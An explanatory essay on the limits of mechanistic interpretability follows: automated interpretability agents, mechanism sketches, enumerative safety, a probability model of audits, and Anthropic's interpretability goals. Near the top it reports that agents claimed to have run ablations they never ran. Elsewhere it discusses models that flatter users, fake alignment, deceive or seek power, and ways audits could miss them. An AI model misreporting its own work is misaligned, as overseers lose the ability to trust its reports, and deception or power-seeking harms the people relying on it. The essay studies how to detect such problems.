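The results in the first column make the agents look better than they were, because there were only five types of role, and always guessing the most common one would have been right 44% of the time. The circuits were also tiny, averaging about two parts. The more encouraging result came from a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers, where the agent running on Claude explained 8 of 10 parts correctly. Newer models would presumably do better.

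The stronger models usually proposed reasonable hypotheses but had trouble testing them, because their plans were incomplete or their code failed. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, describes a worse problem in which agents claimed to have run ablations when their code showed they had not. The talk argues that in 2025 the bottleneck moved from running experiments to reviewing them.

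Comparing agents with human experts doesn't solve this. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) seemed to match experts on six published circuits, but such an agent may have memorized the published answer or guessed it, and the experts' explanations can be incomplete too. Khan and colleagues left the Mary and John circuit out of their benchmark for this reason.

Agents can also help find circuits. *MechRL* (2026) trained an agent to remove edges from a network until only the circuit was left, and the agent then found circuits for behaviours it had not been trained on. Sparse models should make this easier, because each part has fewer connections to check. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* reports that, in both Gemma 2 and weight-sparse models, agents that tested competing hypotheses explained features better than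 a single attempt did.

Using AI agents could make the amount of labour practical, but it wouldn't answer the objection that no person can hold all the detail in mind. If thousands of agents explained a model, people would have to trust another AI system's summary of the agents' findings.

### Whether ordinary networks are tangled at all

Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers behind *Zoom In*, now thinks that nobody needs to untangle ordinary networks first. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay Cammarata wrote at Goodfire, argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 made sense, which Cammarata blames on the network's design and the weak tools of the time. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with later design improvements, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are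 easy to interpret.

Cammarata extends the claim to most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters, and proposes that agents study them directly. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed an acquisition or partnership with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in this work.

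If Cammarata is right, sparse training solves a problem that good dense networks mostly don't have. But Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis, and readable neurons are only part of an explanation. Nikankin and colleagues could already read most of the top arithmetic neurons in Llama3-8B, but they found a bag of heuristics instead of a simple algorithm.

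## What a partial explanation can establish

Every approach researchers have taken since 2025, including sparse training, leaves most of a capable model unexplained. How much that matters depends on what someone wants to conclude. Philosophers of science have long studied explanations with gaps because they are common in biology, and several recent papers apply their ideas to neural networks.

### Parts, activities and organisation

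*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce or maintain a phenomenon. In a heart, the entities include chambers and valves, the activities include contracting and closing, and the organisation is the layout and timing that keep blood moving one way. "The heart pumps blood" gives a function but no mechanism. An equation that predicts pulse from age also gives no mechanism, because it describes a regularity without the parts that produce it.

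OpenAI's circuit for closing a string fits this definition well. Its entities are two neurons and an attention head, its activities are detecting and copying, and its organisation is the path that takes the quote type to the last token. A steering vector fits less well because it doesn't identify the parts that respond. Williams and colleagues note that some philosophers of neuroscience accept causal explanations without mechanisms, so steering results may still have value as explanations.

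*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if it also follows the same steps. Suppose one pupil remembers that 12 × 8 is 96 and another adds 80 and 16. A description of the second pupil's method correctly predicts the first pupil's answer but is wrong about how the first pupil got it.

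Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure explanatory faithfulness by how closely an explanation's activations match the model's at each layer. Taken literally, this test is too easy to pass, because Anthropic's error terms guarantee a match and a cross-layer transcoder can match the activations while skipping a step in the model's computation.

### Mechanism sketches

Philosophers call an account with gaps in its parts or steps a mechanism sketch. People often fill the gaps with verbs such as "activates" or "processes", which indicate that something happens but not how. A complete account has no such gaps, but it can leave out details that are irrelevant to the phenomenon. For example, an explanation of how the heart pumps doesn't have to mention the heart's colour.

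An attribution graph is an incomplete diagram of a model's computation, with error nodes marking some of the gaps. Researchers can estimate how much of the computation those gaps account for, which is an advantage over most diagrams in biology. A biologist who draws an arrow labelled "activates" usually can't estimate how much it leaves out.

Biologists accept incomplete accounts partly because mechanisms are nested. A neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity when explaining a reflex, and someone else can explain the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. The account of the reflex is useful even before anyone has explained the firing. Williams and colleagues argue that no single level is the mechanistic one, and that the most important level depends largely on what researchers want to do.

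Williams and colleagues apply the same reasoning to neural networks and reject the search for one true way to divide a network into parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue instead that each model has a unique ideal explanation, made up of its own computations over the representations it has learned. The two views are partly compatible, since descriptions at several levels could all fit one underlying process, but they differ on whether there is a right answer for feature-finding methods to find. The disagreement between SAEs of different sizes gives some support to Williams and colleagues, although it may only show that SAEs are a poor tool for finding that answer.

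A partial explanation can still support a firm conclusion. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, activity in a motor area on both sides of the brain predicted the movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disturbed but quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. We can conclude, without mapping the individual neurons, that either side can hold the plan and that the connection between them lets one side restore the other.

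### Three kinds of claim

Interpretability results can support claims of very different strength:

- This component contributes to the behaviour.
- This is the main route to the behaviour.
- Nothing else in the model does X.

For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, suppose a graph attributes 6 points of the logit for "Austin" to the path through Texas, 2 to the direct path from Dallas, and 2 to error nodes.

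Researchers test whether the Texas features contribute by weakening them in the original model and checking whether the logit falls. The original model includes everything the graph leaves out, so the unexplained part is active during the test. If someone later works out what the error nodes contain, they will find more contributors, but the Texas features will still count as contributors.

How much a component contributes is harder to establish, because the rest of the system reacts to the intervention. Self-repair can make a component look less important than it is. Hu and colleagues give an example of the opposite error. Suddenly silencing a region of a zebra finch's brain also disrupts circuits further along, and the bird stops singing at once, but a bird with permanent damage to that region recovers its song. Even an accurate measurement shows only that a component matters, and researchers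 need further predictions to find out what it computes.

The claim that Texas is the main route also holds despite the error term, under some conditions. If the error nodes contain a single path worth 2 points, the Texas path is still three times as large. But they could instead contain one path worth +9 and another worth −7, which also add up to 2, and then the largest route would be one that nobody had found. The graph alone can't rule this out. Anthropic's intervention provides evidence against it, because Haiku answered "Sacramento" when the researchers replaced Texas with California, and a strong separate route to "Austin" should have prevented that change. The claim then holds for the prompts they tested, whatever the remainder contains, though the evidence is weaker when researchers have to push features far beyond their normal values.

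A partial explanation can't show that nothing else in the model does X, because that claim covers every part of the model, including the unexplained part, on every input. A small average error doesn't rule out another mechanism. Suppose a transcoder misses 20% of what the layers produce on average, and a hidden mechanism runs on one prompt in a million, where the transcoder misses everything. The hidden mechanism raises the average error only from 20% to 20.00008%, which nobody would notice.

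Researchers can establish narrower negative claims. If a circuit passes OpenAI's sufficiency test, nothing outside the circuit has to vary for the model to do that task on those prompts. The parts outside the circuit, which the test freezes, could still do something dangerous on other prompts.

### Enumerative safety

Some researchers hoped to show that nothing in a model does X by listing every feature and checking the list, a plan known as enumerative safety. Olah and Elhage had early hopes of this kind for interpretability. Marks came to think that many people, perhaps most, had been excited about SAEs because they saw them as a step towards enumerative safety. Marks had not been relying on that plan, but thought that people who had relied on it had good reason to be disappointed.

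The lists of known features are still very short. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, the list covers at most about 3%. Rare concepts are probably more likely to be missing, because an SAE trained on ordinary text reduces its reconstruction error most by learning common ones.

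A full list of a model's features might not be enough to rule out harmful behavior, because some labels would be wrong and harmless features could combine into something harmful. For example, a model needs to represent what a user believes and which answers please people, and it can use both to flatter someone. Checking circuits as well as features would help detect such combinations, but Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits that interact in complex ways.

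Enumerative safety also requires that people can understand every important mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider a related assumption necessary for mechanistic interpretability to succeed, which is that people can understand the algorithms a network uses to generalise. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. A partial explanation needs the principle to hold only for the part being explained, but a guarantee needs it to hold almost everywhere, because any mechanism that nobody can understand might be dangerous.

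### A numerical illustration

An audit can be useful without guaranteeing safety, so it helps to ask how often an incomplete method would catch a problem. The numbers below are illustrative and assume a method that gives a usable account of a quarter of prompts, roughly the share for which Lindsey and colleagues found attribution graphs satisfying.

Suppose a model does something dangerous on one prompt in 1,000, and auditors catch it if they get a usable account of at least one such prompt. The chance of catching it is

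P = 1 − (1 − r × u)ⁿ

Here r is the share of prompts on which the behaviour occurs, u is the chance of a usable account on those prompts, and n is the number of prompts the auditors examine.

If the method fails at random, u is 0.25. With 10,000 prompts, the behaviour should occur about ten times, and the chance of catching it at least once is about 92%.

Now suppose the failures cluster. One prompt in a hundred is unusual, the dangerous behaviour occurs only on unusual prompts, and the method gives a usable account of 1% of those. If it also gives a usable account of 25.2% of ordinary prompts, it still works on a quarter of all prompts. But u is now 0.01, and the chance of catching the behaviour falls to about 10%.

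| Prompts examined | Failures at random | 1% of unusual prompts usable | No unusual prompts usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22% | 1% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 10% | 0% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 0% |

Auditors who only measured the method's overall success rate would see 25% in all three cases.

The difference also affects how reassuring a clean audit is. Suppose the auditors initially think there is a 10% chance that the model has this behaviour, then examine 10,000 prompts and find nothing. If failures are random, their estimate should fall to about 0.9%. If the method works on 1% of unusual prompts, their estimate should fall only to about 9.1%.

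There is some evidence that real failures cluster. Haiku's graph failed on a disguised request, and Google DeepMind's SAEs lost the most useful information on unfamiliar prompts. The illustration also favours the method by assuming that auditors recognise the behaviour in any usable account, however partial.

Auditors can improve their chances by deliberately looking for unusual prompts. If they examined 10,000 unusual prompts instead of a random mix, the behaviour would occur on one in ten, and they would have a greater than 99.9% chance of catching it even if the method succeeded only 1% of the time. This only works if they can guess what kind of unusual prompt matters, and it doesn't help if the method never works on those prompts.

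### Whether vague interpretability is already useful

Marks doesn't think the value of interpretability depends on completeness, and isn't sure that exhaustive, highly accurate explanations would make much more possible than approximate ones. Marks argues that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, "shitty, vague interpretability should already be useful". Smith and colleagues also think a decent approximation might be good enough for several goals, including debugging strange failures and detecting a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

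Marks's test works well for claims about contributions and main routes. Researchers can use a rough account of what a component does to design an experiment, and a better account to design better experiments. The test works less well for enumerative safety, because a partial list can't rule out dangers it omits. A method could be of little use until it was nearly complete and then become very valuable, so a method's failure today wouldn't prove that Gao's more ambitious goal is worthless. But no method is close to complete, so auditors now have to choose among approximate ones.

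Marks expects most of interpretability's value to come from "enabling oversight of cognition, despite not having data that isolates that cognition". Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value to revealing problems nobody anticipated, a common justification for the research.

One of Marks's examples is a model trained to answer questions correctly. It might learn to give the answer it represents as true, or the answer it predicts the human believes. The training data can't distinguish these mechanisms when they produce the same answer, and when they differ, the human may unknowingly reward the wrong one. More data of the same kind won't solve this, but someone who could recognise the two mechanisms inside the model might be able to suppress one.

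Marks sees the experiment on predicting professions from biographies in the same way. Marks was impressed that it removed the influence of gender without data that isolated it, more than that it discovered the influence. Marks knew of only one other technique that could do this, the concept bottleneck network, which makes its predictions through a set of named concepts. Simply deleting gendered words also worked, which made Marks less confident that the method would work in harder cases but didn't change the argument for why it might.

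A reader doubted that the problem would arise in practice. Interpretability takes a lot of effort, and the reader thought people could probably create the missing data with a similar amount.

That seems right for the biographies, since anyone can write about male nurses and female surgeons, but less convincing for the question-answering model. To create data for that model, people need questions that the model gets right and the human gets wrong, and an independent way to know the answers. Experimenters can arrange this today by withholding information from the human. It will get harder on questions that no person can check.

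Even in Marks's preferred use, researchers eventually need to rule out other mechanisms. They can suppress a mechanism that makes the model tell people what they already believe after showing only that it contributes to that behavior, but to be sure that the remaining model is honest, they would have to show that no other mechanism does the same thing. Without that evidence, the intervention could still make the model more honest, but researchers couldn't treat it as proof of honesty.

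### Amodei's goal for detecting problems

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei described a long-term aim of giving a state-of-the-art model something like a brain scan, with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Anthropic's goal was to reach a point by 2027 where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei's own prediction was more cautious. He bet strongly that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, but he worried that AI might advance too quickly to allow that much time.

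This goal is less demanding than enumerative safety because "most" allows for exceptions. Doctors use scans that miss some diseases, and a model scan with a known detection rate would be valuable too. Researchers can estimate this rate by planting problems in models and counting how many an audit finds, as in the auditing game. But the estimate applies to real problems only if the method misses them about as often as it misses planted ones, and clustering could make those rates differ.

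In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei presented interpretability as one of several independent safeguards and said Anthropic had begun using it in audits before release. He argued that it can "in principle" show what a model would do in situations nobody can test, and compared this to opening a watch that keeps good time and finding a weakness that will make it fail next month. The comparison works for finding a fault, since one worn gear is enough. To conclude that the watch won't fail, a watchmaker has to inspect every part that could break. That is possible because a watch has few parts, but nobody has a complete list of the parts of a language model.

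Anthropic set a different standard in its published safety goals. According to *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety roadmap, the company aimed for interpretability to give "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" by October 2026. It had moderate confidence in the interpretability parts of the goal and high confidence in the rest. One concern was that interpretability work on a new model might not be finished before the model's release.

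Partial explanations can meet that standard. The steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 arguably did, because they raised a possibility that wasn't apparent from the model's perfect score on the honeypots. Auditors can get useful evidence from a model's internals this way without knowing what share of problems they would miss.

On 19 October 2026, Anthropic reported that interpretability had become "an important part" of how it assesses alignment and that all its recent system cards included interpretability evidence. In the same update, it retired the broader alignment goal that included this work while it reconsidered which goals are most effective. The remaining dated goals on its public roadmap concern security, misuse, policy and the monitoring of internal development. The update shows that Anthropic uses interpretability regularly, but it gives no detection rate to compare with the 2025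 goal.

Amodei still treats understanding as part of a race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he warned that AI systems that help build their successors could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he named three things that decide whether people lose control of a model: how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.
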